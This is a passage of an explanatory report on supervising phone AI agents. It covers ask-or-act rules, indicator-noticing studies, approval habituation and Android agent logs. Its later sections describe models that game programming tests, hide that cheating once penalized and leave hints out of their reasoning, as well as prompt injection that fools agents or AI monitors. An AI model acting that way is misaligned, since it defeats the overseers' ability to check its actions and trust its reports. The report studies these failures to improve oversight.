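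*VeriOS* (2025) has the agent make a similar decision before every action. The agent looks at a screenshot and classifies the situation as normal or as one of several "untrustworthy" types, such as an unexpected pop-up. It must ask the user if the situation is untrustworthy and act otherwise. Once the user answers, the agent must act before it can ask again. This prevents endless questions, but it could force the agent to guess if the answer is unclear. For example, a user who replies "the usual" to the milk question may have two usual brands.

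*ColorAgent* (2025) trains an agent to ask questions and to use the answers as separate skills. Some training examples teach the agent when to ask and how to phrase the question. Others include a question with the user's answer and teach the agent to choose its next action accordingly. An agent trained only to ask might ask which milk to buy, receive the answer "oat", and still select whole milk.

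#### Missed and needless questions

The clearest figures on both kinds of mistake come from *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and Ohio State University. It tested seven models on 130 tasks in a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. Each agent received a history of 3,051 actions a fictional user had taken on the phone, and could ask questions of a language model playing that user.

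Every task left out some details. For example, when the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can identify the restaurant from past reservations without asking. It still has to ask what time to book and how many people are coming, because past reservations can't settle those details for tomorrow.

Some details were known only to the user. Ning and colleagues measured what share of these details the agent asked for, and what share of its requests obtained a new one. The table instead shows the share of these details that the agent did not ask for and the share of its requests that were needless. A request is needless if the information is in the history, irrelevant or already requested.

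| Model | Necessary details it never asked for | Needless requests | Tasks completed entirely correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.8% | 34.2% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.3% | 39.6% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.1% | 22.9% | 36.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.1% | 25.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 74.3% | 39.6% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 89.4% | 29.4% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.8% | 29.4% | 26.2% |

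All seven models asked users too few questions. More than half of the tasks contained at least one detail that only the user knew, but even Claude Opus 5 sent only about one message for every three tasks. It operated the apps well, averaging 91.6% for carrying out the required actions. When it failed, it had usually taken the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as booking a table for two when four people were coming.

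When Ning and colleagues added a separate phase for clarifying the request, the agents asked for more of the missing details and completed more tasks, but a larger share of their requests was unnecessary. Whether this helps users depends on E and I, and the benchmark assigns no value to either. It treats a missing party size the same as a missing minor preference, and it doesn't simulate situations where the user is driving or asleep.

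An agent with better memory can avoid asking some questions. *MemU-Bench* (2026) tested a large Qwen model on phone tasks with missing information. The model completed 13.6% of them without help, 39.0% when it could ask the user for a rough clue, and 52.5% when it had a memory of the user's past activity in apps. Asking took extra steps, while memory made the agent more efficient. The clues were rough because people often forget details, which is realistic for something like last week's groceries. The agent that asked had no access to the user's history, so the comparison doesn't show how well the two methods would work together.

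Memory also has limits. It can show that the user normally buys whole milk, but not that a guest who can't drink it is coming tonight. An agent that has been right for months may be very confident in its choice even though it doesn't know about the guest.

### Fixed rules and confidence

A phone can avoid estimating p by using a fixed rule, such as "always confirm a purchase". Gemini, for example, hands the final step of a transaction to the user. Under the ask-or-act rule, the agent instead asks only when its confidence is too low for what is at stake.

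The fixed rule protects against an overconfident agent. An agent that is wrongly 98% sure of the slot would skip the question, but it would still have to stop before paying, and the user could notice the mistake in the summary. The rule is also predictable, so a user can put the phone away knowing that, if the software follows the rule, they won't return to an $84 charge they never approved.

The two approaches give almost the same result when errors are serious. If a wrong purchase is as bad for the user as losing five hours, asking is worthwhile unless the agent is more than 99.8% likely to be right. Its maker would need records of thousands of comparable purchases to check that the agent is that reliable, so always asking is safer until those records exist.

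The ask-or-act rule also has a flaw that improving the agent's confidence would not fix. The rule treats a question only as a way to catch errors, so a large enough D could justify paying without permission while the user is asleep. But asking also lets the user decide whether the agent may spend the money at all. They may have planned to compare prices or cancel the order, and even if the agent correctly guesses what they would have said, it still doesn't have their consent.

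A fixed rule such as "always confirm a purchase" does not cover other harms, such as sending an embarrassing message or deleting photos. The confirmation can also come too late if the evening delivery slots fill up while the agent is still putting items in the cart. The agent also has to recognize that an action is a purchase. A button labelled "Start free trial" may lead to a monthly charge, and some shops place an order with a single tap. Android cannot tell such a tap from any other, but it could recognize an app function called "place order" by its name.

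Rules that are too broad make the agent ask needless questions. If the agent has bought the same $4 coffee every morning for a year, it may be 99% likely to be right, and a mistake might waste five minutes. Asking for confirmation then saves the user three seconds on average, but answering takes longer than that.

Asking only when confidence is low handles the coffee better and can catch doubts that no designer anticipated, such as two flatmates with the same first name. It fails when the agent misses a reason for doubt. The agent that books a table for two may never have considered the number of guests, so nothing lowered its confidence. Prompt injection could also raise the agent's confidence, for example through hidden text claiming that the user had already approved a new address. A fixed rule enforced by Android, outside the agent's model, would still trigger the question.

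The two methods can work together if the phone applies the fixed rule to payments, deletions and messages to other people, and the agent uses its confidence for everything else. The agent could then add questions but never remove a required one. Users could adjust the boundary between asking and acting, as in Horvitz's LookOut, which let them set the probabilities at which it would do each.

A spending limit would probably be easier to understand than a probability. A user might allow purchases of up to $20 from shops they have used before and require approval for anything else. The phone would have to apply the limit to a running total, because otherwise an agent could make five purchases of $19 without asking.

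## Do people notice and check what the interface shows?

An agent's message can prevent a wrong order only if the user notices it, reads it and recognizes the mistake. If a user notices 80% of an agent's messages, reads 80% of those and recognizes half of the errors in them, the user catches 32% of the errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5). This share is r in the ask-or-act rule.

### Noticing a small signal

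The closest evidence on noticing comes from webcam lights and from Android's camera and microphone indicators, which are about as small as a Halo icon. In *Somebody’s Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues tested 98 people on laptops with a blue light beside the webcam. While they read, wrote an essay, played a game or watched a talk, the webcam recorded them for ten seconds and the light came on. Afterwards, 28% mentioned the light when asked whether anything unexpected had happened, and 45% chose it from a list of possible events. The recordings support the higher figure, since 49% looked at the camera, all within four seconds.

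The same people then took a test on paper in front of the laptop, and the light came on again. This time 5% noticed it, even with the list to remind them. Someone cooking with their phone on the table is in much the same situation.

Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators*, tested Android's camera and microphone indicator on 120 people, using a simulation of Android that ran on their own phones. The researchers first explained and demonstrated the indicator. In one task, a music app used the microphone while the participant looked for a song. In another, Twitter used the camera while the participant posted a tweet. Neither app had a reason to do this, and only the indicator revealed it. Six of the 120 people noticed, including four of the 33 who already had a version of Android with these indicators.

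Distraction explains only part of why people missed the indicator. Guerra and colleagues later showed people screenshots of the task, including one with the indicator, and asked again. Of the 114 who had missed it, 10 now picked the right screenshot. The other 104 had no task to distract them but still did not spot the dot or connect it with the camera or microphone.

In an eye-tracking experiment, how long people looked at a privacy indicator depended heavily on what they were doing. Guerra, Milanese and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Attention and Privacy Indicators in Android*, used phone cameras to follow the gaze of 29 students while an indicator appeared for eight seconds. The students looked at Android's standard indicator for an average of 966 milliseconds during a quiz and zero during a game. They looked at a pulsing disk for more than two seconds in the quiz but only about a fifth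 of a second in the game. A coloured bar that slid along the top edge went almost unseen in both, so movement alone does not make a signal noticeable. Eye tracking with a phone camera is imprecise, and every student saw the indicators in the same order, so the difference between the quiz and the game is more convincing than the ranking of the designs.

Portnoff's and Guerra's groups also tried much larger signals. Portnoff's group filled the laptop's screen with a red, see-through camera symbol that blinked three times and then shrank into a corner. Guerra's group used a five-second pop-up that named the app and showed what it was using, with red bands pulsing at the sides of the screen.

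| Situation | Noticed the standard indicator | Noticed the larger signal |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a talk on the laptop | 41% | 93% |
| Doing a test on paper beside the laptop | 5% | 59% |
| Phone app secretly using the camera | 0% | 84% |
| Phone app secretly using the microphone | 21% | 58% |

The phone figures come from groups of only 19 people, some of whom had taken part in the earlier experiment, but the improvement is too large to attribute to chance. Neither study tested what happens when people see the large signal every day.

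Noticing the red symbol also did not help people understand it. Of those who had it on their screen while watching the talk, 25% reported that the webcam had recorded them, compared with 38% of those who had just the light. This difference could be due to chance. Some remembered red arrows or shapes. An agent's app chooses its own Halo icon, so a user may notice a bell or a raised hand without knowing that the agent is waiting for an answer.

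Sound does not reliably alert people. In a phone experiment in *Aware* (2016), malicious software secretly took a photo while people browsed the web, and 18% of them noticed the shutter sound.

All these experiments measured how people respond to unexpected events. Someone who has just ordered groceries through an agent expects news and may look for it, so they should notice a question from the agent more often than people noticed the camera dot. The figures apply more directly to surprises, such as an agent starting a task nobody requested, or a basket icon turning into a question mark ten minutes after the user last looked. People could overlook even a mark drawn by Android itself if it were as small as the camera dot.

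Whether people notice a signal also depends on how long it stays visible. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Privacy indicators*, Android treats camera or microphone use as active while it continues and for five seconds afterward, so someone who glances at the status bar a minute later won't see a dot. Halo's state icon stays until the agent's app replaces it, so it better suits people who check only now and then.

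### Reading a familiar prompt

A permission prompt is harder to miss because it covers part of the screen and waits for an answer, but people can answer without reading it. Until 2015, Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user had to accept the whole list or give up the app. Using an internet survey and a laboratory experiment, Felt and colleagues (2012) found that these lists did not help most people make correct security decisions. Android has since asked for each permission when an app first needs it. Guerra and colleagues note in their review of this research that people still often agree without paying much attention, because they think the app won't work otherwise. People have the same reason to agree to an agent's requests, since Gemini can't order groceries for a user who doesn't let it open the shop's app.

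People also pay less attention to a prompt as they see it repeatedly, an effect called habituation. Anderson and colleagues (2016) used eye tracking to link this effect to memory, finding that people look less closely at a warning they recognize. A prompt that needs attention usually looks like the harmless ones before it. For example, a user who has confirmed forty deliveries to the right address will see nearly the same panel when the agent chooses an old address for the forty-first.

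#### How often people approve and interrupt

The most detailed figures on how people supervise AI agents come from programming, not phones. Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, asks the user by default to approve each action. gu-log (2026), a blog that summarizes an Anthropic engineering post, and Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* both report that users approve 93% of these requests. gu-log concludes that the prompts offer only the appearance of security.

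The approval rate alone can't show whether users check the actions they approve. If 93 of every 100 proposed actions are harmless, a careful reader will approve those 93 and refuse the seven harmful ones. Someone who refuses seven at random will have the same approval rate but let through nearly all the harmful actions. To tell the two apart, Anthropic would have to report how many harmful actions users approved.

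Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. A turn ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

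Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. This is plausible, but the figures could have other causes. An agent that doesn't need approvals may work longer in each turn, giving the user more time to interrupt. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it.

Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons people interrupted it. The most common, at 32%, was to give missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some people interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. An interruption therefore does not always mean that someone caught an error. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice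 as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

These habits may not carry over to a grocery agent. The people in Anthropic's sample had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the report came out in February had averaged about five a day. Someone who orders groceries once a week would need more than 14 years to reach 750 orders. A typical turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so a programmer can easily stay at the screen until it ends. Programmers can also often restore an earlier version of a file, whereas the shop may not take back an order. Phone users may come to approve everything just as readily without developing the habit of stepping in.

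### Judging whether the agent is right

Someone who reads a message carefully still has to decide whether to believe it. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See describe trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much rely on it when it is wrong, while those who trust it too little do work that it would have done correctly, like the people who took over from the DroidRetriever agent when it could have recovered by itself.

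Lee and See add that trust should be specific to each part of the job. An agent may copy last week's items almost perfectly but often choose the wrong address. A user who trusts it about 90% for the whole job will check the items too much and the address too little.

Watching a system that usually works also makes people worse at stepping in. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial control rooms, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that operators who only monitor a process lose track of its current state and get less practice at running it, yet have to take over at the most difficult moments. She also cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. A grocery order doesn't take that long, but the user has usually been looking at something else. When Gemini hands over at the checkout, they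 have to work out which order it copied and what it changed before they can judge the total.

#### An experiment with plans and approvals

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people are better at judging an agent when they take part in its work. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The six tasks included changing money, paying a credit card bill, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan.

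He and colleagues divided 248 people into four groups. The first let the agent plan and act alone, the second approved or changed each action, the third edited the plan before the agent carried it out, and the fourth did both. After each stage, participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted the agent to give a correct result. The researchers counted an answer as calibrated if the person trusted good work or distrusted bad work.

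Taking part did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the agent, and it did not improve their calibration. Their judgements were calibrated 50% of the time for the plans, which is no better than chance, and about 64% of the time for the results.

The currency task shows the problem most clearly. The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, but the agent's plan put both transactions into one step, and the software could perform only one action per step. The plan failed every time in the two groups that could not edit it, yet 89% of people in one group and 80% in the other trusted it. Trust was about the same for the flight booking, at 87% and 84%, though that plan was perfect and nearly always worked.

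Some of the other misjudgements were less serious than the scores suggest. He et al. also rated the credit card plan as imperfect, so they counted anyone who trusted it as wrong, even though the agent working alone got the right result 78% of the time.

The table shows how often three of the tasks ended correctly, and the average for all six.

| Task | Agent alone | User approves each action | User edits the plan | User does both |
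|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency: two transactions in one step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Trip: good plan, but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Alarm: good plan, few errors | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Approving each action helped with the trip because users could compare the action containing the error with their request. More than three quarters of that group still ended up with a wrong trip. Editing the plan made the results worse for the alarm because people introduced mistakes into a correct plan. These effects largely cancelled out, and the differences between the averages were not statistically significant.

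The participants were engaged in the task. Of the 124 people who could change the agent's actions, 114 did so at least once, and everyone earned a small bonus for correct results. People who were generally inclined to trust such systems were somewhat worse at judging the results. So were people with more experience with automatic assistants, although that experience apparently made them more comfortable.

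GPT-3.5 was already old when the study appeared, and current agents make fewer obvious mistakes. Checking may not be any easier, though, because the remaining errors may be harder to find and people have less reason to look for them. Gemini's action plan resembles the plans in the study, so a user's approval is weak evidence that the plan is right.

#### Why more trust can mean fewer errors caught

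An interface can make people more willing to accept an agent's work without helping them tell good work from bad. Suppose an agent prepares 100 grocery orders, of which 10 are wrong. With a plain list of items, users accept 80 of the 90 correct orders and five of the wrong ones. After the designer adds a friendly summary and a large green tick, users accept 89 of the correct orders and nine of the wrong ones.

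Acceptance has risen from 85% to 98%, and a survey would probably find that people trust the new design more. But people now catch one error instead of five. The new design could still be better if the errors are trivial, because people also reject nine fewer correct orders. A trust rating can't show whether it is better. The designer has to know which orders were wrong and count how many of them people accepted.

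People in the TaskVM study felt more in control with its interface than with a chat window, but they were no better at correcting the agent.

### "Supervise it closely"

*Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps* (Android Authority, February 2026) reported a warning in the code of a test version of the Google app. It tells first-time users of screen automation that Gemini can make mistakes, and continues: "You’re responsible for what it does on your behalf, so supervise it closely." A longer version adds that they can stop Gemini, view its progress and take control. Android Authority called the instruction counterproductive for a feature meant to handle routine tasks with little human involvement.

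Three weeks later, Google gave the public much the same instruction as the test version had. Its launch announcement promised that people would be free to keep using their phones, and a footnote below that promise reads "Supervise closely, interrupt when needed."

There is a reasonable case for the warning. The user chose the task and is often the only one who knows what a correct result looks like, for example that last week's order went to a friend's house. The user can open the live view and stop the agent, and Gemini is supposed to leave the final step of a purchase to them so they can check the cart. Telling people plainly that the agent makes mistakes should reduce over-reliance, and users who bear no responsibility might hand over tasks carelessly.

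But a user can't closely supervise the order while using the phone for something else. If the order takes three minutes, many people could reorder the groceries by hand in the time they'd spend watching. If they look at a map instead, the experiments on indicators suggest that they could easily miss a small change at the top of the screen and not press stop in time.

The warning also makes users responsible for catching errors, though they have less information than Google. Google can count Gemini's errors across many users and find which apps or steps cause them, while a household sees only a few of its own. Users are also unlikely to remember a warning shown at first use by the time they place their fortieth order.

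It is easier to justify holding users responsible for something they had a fair chance to check. If Gemini shows the items, address, delivery time and total before payment, it is reasonable to expect the user to read them. It is much less reasonable to hold them responsible for a purchase Gemini makes without permission while they follow a map, since the product is designed to let them look away. A more useful warning would name what to check, such as "Check the address and total before you pay." The text Android Authority found includes some specific advice, such as not to use the feature in emergencies or enter payment details in the chat.

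### Remedies and their costs

#### Fewer prompts

Anthropic responded to constant approval prompts by adding an auto mode to Claude Code, in which another AI model decides whether an action may go ahead. gu-log describes it as a middle way between asking the user about every action and asking about none. This requires less of the user's attention, and a model does not get bored with prompts as people do.

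But the checking model also misses things. In August 2026, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, discussed an evaluation in which auto mode would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. He still considers auto mode better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, because he doesn't expect tired people to make safe decisions. He worries more about prompt injection, and hidden instructions might fool the checking model too.

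The approval figures for Claude Code don't include how often people miss the same cases, so there is no human baseline for judging an 11% miss rate. That rate would be good if people missed half of those cases, but poor if they missed 5%. The figures also can't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully once there are fewer of them.

#### Prompts that differ by risk

A phone could show progress with a small icon and use a larger, different signal for payments or deletions. The experiments with pop-ups and full-screen symbols show that people notice stronger signals. *Privacy Salience* (2018), a survey of research on making privacy risks visible, also describes a study suggesting that more noticeable warnings could reduce dangerous installations.

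People who know a task is risky may still miss a mistake in its plan. In He and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a task as riskier were less likely to trust its plan and less confident in their own judgement. Yet most people trusted the flawed plans, which were for the three tasks the researchers had classed as high-risk.

Large signals interrupt people even when nothing is wrong, and they will probably lose their effect if every shop's agent uses them for every order. Someone also has to decide which actions are risky. If the software classes a change of address as low-risk, the user gets only a small icon for an error that could send the food to another house.

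#### Checks that require a choice

A prompt can also require more than a tap on "yes". In He and colleagues' experiment, people who supervised the actions had to let each one proceed, describe what was wrong, or choose a different action themselves. This raised the success rate for the trip from 6% to 23%. But participants reported a higher workload when they took part, and the researchers paid people who did both kinds of checking for an extra 10 minutes beyond the expected 30. The alarm task also shows that people who can change everything may change something that was right.

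A grocery agent could ask the user only about details that the user knows and the agent often gets wrong. Instead of "Pay $84?", the checkout screen could show the two addresses on the account, with neither selected, and have the user pick where the food should go. Picking one would take a few seconds and be harder to do without reading. But a hurried user could tap the wrong address when the agent had already chosen the right one, so this makes sense only where the agent makes mistakes more often than the user.

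## Can the agent's account be believed, and what can the system record itself?

If the groceries arrive at a friend's house, the user may ask the agent why it chose that address. The agent might reply, "I used the address from last week's order because you asked me to repeat it." That answer is plausible, but the user can't tell by reading it whether the old order caused the choice, and the agent's maker often can't either.

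### Why a model's reasons are hard to check

People write the rules of an ordinary program, so if a shop's app always suggests the last address a customer used, a developer can find the line of code responsible and change it. The model behind an agent has no such line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs are close to what its makers want, and each number can take part in many unrelated decisions. To choose a tap, the model turns the request and the screenshot into numbers, then combines them with its learned numbers through many layers of arithmetic to produce a probability for each possible next piece of output. Researchers call learned systems opaque because an engineer can print this whole calculation without finding a rule about addresses.

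When the user asks why the model chose the address, the model runs the same kind of calculation again, with the question as part of the input, and produces words that fit that input. It does not look up its reason for the choice, because the first run left no readable record of it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's explanation of its answer with the calculation that produced it. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, its reply described a different calculation, the method taught in schools of adding the units and carrying the one.

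An explanation of a decision is faithful if it names what actually caused the decision. An explanation can consist of true statements and still be unfaithful. Suppose the agent writes that it chose a brand of oat milk because it was the cheapest. The brand may well be the cheapest on the page, but the agent may have chosen it because it was at the top. A tester could move the cheapest brand further down and run the task again. If the agent now picks a more expensive brand from the top of the page, the explanation was unfaithful.

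Many current models also write a reasoning trace, a set of working notes, before they answer or act. There is more reason to believe the trace than an explanation written later, because the trace becomes part of the model's input and can affect what the model does next. It may still leave out something that had a larger effect.

### What experiments have found

Researchers usually test a model's explanations by planting a cause for its answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In an early test from 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, but only one of 426 explanations for such biased answers mentioned the pattern. Those models are long out of date and lacked the training in long reasoning that later ones received.

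Anthropic repeated the idea with reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. In some cases they added that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and in others they hid the answer in the data accompanying the question. When a hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, they checked whether the model's reasoning trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

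In another part of the study, Anthropic trained a model on questions where a planted hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of the questions. In five of the six versions of this test, it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

These hints were easy to use: a model can copy a hinted answer without any working, so it has little need to write about the hint. Some choices in a grocery order, such as taking the first brand on the page, can also be made without any working, and a trace may be least informative about these. Finding a delivery slot that fits around two appointments takes several steps, and more of them are likely to appear in the trace.

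*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of ordinary questions, with nothing planted in them. One question might ask whether one place is further south than another, and the second would swap the places. A model that answers "yes" to both has contradicted itself, often while giving a tidy argument for each answer. The study found consistent patterns of such contradictions in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it used its reasoning mode.

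Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly in one study and very well in the other. Anthropic measured how often the model left out a cause that the researchers knew about. Arcuschin and colleagues could count only failures that produced contradictions, so a model consistently influenced by something it never mentions would pass their test. Neither figure estimates how reliably an agent that buys groceries would explain its actions.

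A 2026 study, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, tested whether models can control their written reasoning when asked to. A typical task was to reason about a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final answer. This is mildly reassuring about deliberate concealment, since a model that can't keep one word out of its reasoning would probably struggle to keep a whole plan out of it. It does not show that the reasoning is complete. It also gives a reason to treat the agent's message to the user with more caution than its reasoning, because the model has much more control over the message.

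Newer models are not necessarily easier to check. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in its model GPT-6 Astra, meaning that a person or another program was less able to detect what the model was doing by reading its reasoning.

### Why imperfect reasoning is still worth reading

An agent's reasoning trace can reveal an error even if it doesn't fully account for the decision. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model, used to detect the cheating, caught 60% of cases when it read only the actions and 95% when it could also read the reasoning.

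A grocery agent's notes might include "can't read the size, assuming one litre". A checker would then know to verify the size, even if the notes left out why the agent had opened that product.

A warning sign in the notes is much stronger evidence than a lack of one. Suppose an agent prepares 100 orders and 10 are wrong. A checker reads the notes and flags six of the wrong orders, along with five of the 90 correct ones. More than half of the flagged orders are wrong, so each deserves a closer look. Of the 89 unflagged orders, four are wrong, or about 4.5%. That is lower than the original 10%, but still too high to skip the check before paying.

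Baker and colleagues also tried training the model not to write down plans to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it. A company that penalizes worrying notes to make its agent look more trustworthy could therefore destroy the evidence that made the notes useful.

These notes are probably better suited to another program than to a person, because few people would read several pages about a grocery order, and a persuasive reason can make people less likely to check the order itself.

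### Four kinds of evidence about one order

For the question "What did the agent do?", the evidence about a grocery order ranks roughly as in this table, strongest first.

| Evidence | Who produces it | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's receipt | The shop | That the shop accepted an order, with its items, address and total | Whether the user asked for those items, or whether the agent or the user pressed the button |
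| The system record | Android | Which agent used which app, and when | What the agent did inside the app |
| The agent's summary | The agent's app | What the agent reports having done, including on remote servers | Whether the report is correct |
| The agent's stated reasons | The agent's model | Which causes to investigate | What actually caused the choice |

The receipt comes first because the shop will act on its own records, whatever the agent reports. If the agent reports two cartons of milk and the shop has recorded one, one carton will arrive. The receipt has this value only if the user gets it directly from the shop, in its app or by e-mail. If the agent reads the receipt and reports "Order confirmed, $84", the user is relying on the agent's summary, and the agent could have misread the page.

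A missing receipt proves less than a receipt does. The shop may have sent the e-mail late, or to an old address.

The system record has little detail and contains no items, but it can be used to disprove the agent's claims because the agent's model does not write it. If the agent claims to have compared prices in two shops' apps on the phone, but a complete record shows that it opened only one, the claim is false. A record showing that it opened both would not prove that it compared prices.

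Comparing the receipt with the system record can help settle who placed an order. If an agent session ran from 6:01 to 6:05 and the order was confirmed at 6:04, the agent probably placed it. But the user may have taken over at 6:03 to pay, so Android would also have to record takeovers. It is well placed to do so because it passes on touches from both the user and the agent.

The agent's summary covers more of what happened than any other source. It can explain in one sentence that the milk had sold out, the agent left it off the list and the delivery slot moved to eight. No other source connects these events, and for an order placed in the cloud there may be no system record to compare it with. A user should read the summary to learn what to check, then verify it against the receipt.

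The ranking depends on the question. If the user wants to know why the order went to a friend's house, the receipt can only confirm that it did, but the agent's stated reason can be tested. The user could remove the friend's address from last week's order or from the account, then have the agent prepare the same order again, stopping at the cart. If the agent's choice doesn't change in the way its explanation implies, something else caused it, such as text hidden in a product page. One run isn't conclusive, because a model can make different choices from the same input.

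### Building the approval screen from real values

An approval screen often appears before there is a receipt, so it has to use other evidence. If the agent writes the screen, the user approves the agent's description of the order. The screen could show "$84, delivered home" while the order contains a friend's address. The agent may not be deceiving the user. It may have mistaken the friend's address for the user's home address earlier in the task, then filled in the order and described it based on that mistake.

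The screen should instead take its text from the values that the action will use. When an agent calls an app function, Android can read those values because the request passes through it with the parameters the agent filled in. Android could hold a "place order" request, show the user its address and items, and release that exact request when the user agrees.

This needs some cooperation from the shop. A parameter such as "address 2" means nothing to a user, so the shop's app would have to supply the street name. The total may not be in the request, because the shop calculates it. A safer design would use two functions. The first would prepare the order and return a quote with the items, address, delivery slot and total. The second would place the order with that quote and fail if anything in it had changed. The user would then approve the shop's figures instead of the agent's.

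Android has no parameters to display when an agent uses screen automation, so the best available values are those on the shop's own checkout page, where Gemini is already meant to leave the last step to the user. A summary beside that page could point out what the agent changed. For a purchase through a remote server, the shop or payment company could send the details to the phone for approval without passing them through the agent.

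Showing real values removes one source of error, the difference between what the agent describes and what it does. It won't protect a user who doesn't read them, and it can't show that the order itself was a bad idea.

### What Android records, and what users can see

In May 2026, Google promised "operational transparency" in *Android's Agentic Future*, through indicators while an agent works, activity logs afterwards and source code that outsiders can inspect. While Gemini operates an app, for example, a small notification that the user can't dismiss stays at the top of the screen. The logs are at different stages of release.

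| Record | State in early December 2026 | What it offers the user |
|---|---|---|
| Agents page | Released for Pixel phones on 10 November | A list of agents that can use apps |
| History of AI assistants in the Privacy Dashboard | Announced; probably not released | Which assistants were active in the last 24 hours, and which apps they used |
| Access history for app functions | In Android's source code | Unknown; only software with a special permission can read it |
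| Private Compute Core logs | Released for Pixel phones on 10 November | Data leaving a protected part of the phone, if the user turns logging on |

#### The Agents page

Android's settings have an Agents page under "Security & privacy" and then "Privacy controls". *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (Mehta, 2026) described a test version of the page in late August. According to a note on the page, it listed "agents that can access info or take actions within apps". The list was empty, and there was a suggestion to install an agent. Mint included an Agents dashboard among the features of the public release in November but didn't describe what it contained.

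Based on that note, the page appears to show permissions. It can show that Gemini is allowed to use the grocery app, but not that Gemini ordered anything yesterday. This distinction is easy to miss because people have called the page a dashboard for tracking agents.

Android's interface for developers gives a better idea of what the page may eventually contain. Google's *AppInteractionManager* reference for version 37.2 describes settings screens that list all "interactors", Google's general term for agents. A user could open an agent to see which apps it can access, or open the grocery app to see which agents can access it. The second view would be more useful to someone who has just found a strange order. The reference describes only the purpose of these screens, and they may look different or be missing on a particular phone.

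The list may include access that the user never chose to give. According to Google's *AppFunctionManager*, Android gives agents permanent access to an app's functions by default, unless the app's developer has declared that the app supports asking the user at the time of use. The user has to find the setting to restrict or block that access. Google plans to stop honouring the declaration in a future version of Android, but doesn't explain what will replace the default.

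Android separately marks access that the system granted in advance, access that the user granted and access that the user refused, according to aospbooks' *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, an unofficial guide to Android's source code. An Agents page could use these marks to label the grocery shop "Allowed when the app was installed" and the taxi app "Allowed by you".

The Agents page won't show every AI app. The list of agents that may call other apps' functions identifies each one by its name and digital signature. The signature stops a fake app from passing as an approved agent. Liao's code change, *Merge "Enable agent allowlist" into main*, removed the commands that could turn this list off. But a chatbot that uses its own servers to order groceries doesn't need to be on the list, so it might not appear on the page even if the user relies on it every week.

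#### The 24-hour history

Google has probably not released the record that most people would expect a page about agents to show. The Privacy Dashboard in Android's settings already shows when apps used the camera, microphone or location. Google announced that the dashboard would "soon" also show which AI assistants had been active in the last 24 hours and which apps they had used. Android Authority's *Android will soon show what AI assistants are doing on your phone* noted at the time that Google had given no release date.

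Mehta confirmed at the end of August that the history was not yet available. Mint's November list of new features doesn't include it, and neither does ENTER.CO's *Android 17 mejora la seguridad y estos son los Pixel compatibles*, which describes the features Google highlighted on 1 December. Both lists cover privacy features, so it would be odd for them to omit the history if it had been released, though Google could have released it without publicity.

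For the grocery order, the promised history might show that Gemini was active at six o'clock and used the shop's app. A user could then notice an agent working at an unexpected time or in an unexpected app, but could not check what it had ordered. The history would also cover only 24 hours, so a user who ordered on Monday evening for delivery on Wednesday would find nothing about the order there when the wrong food arrived.

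#### The access history for app functions

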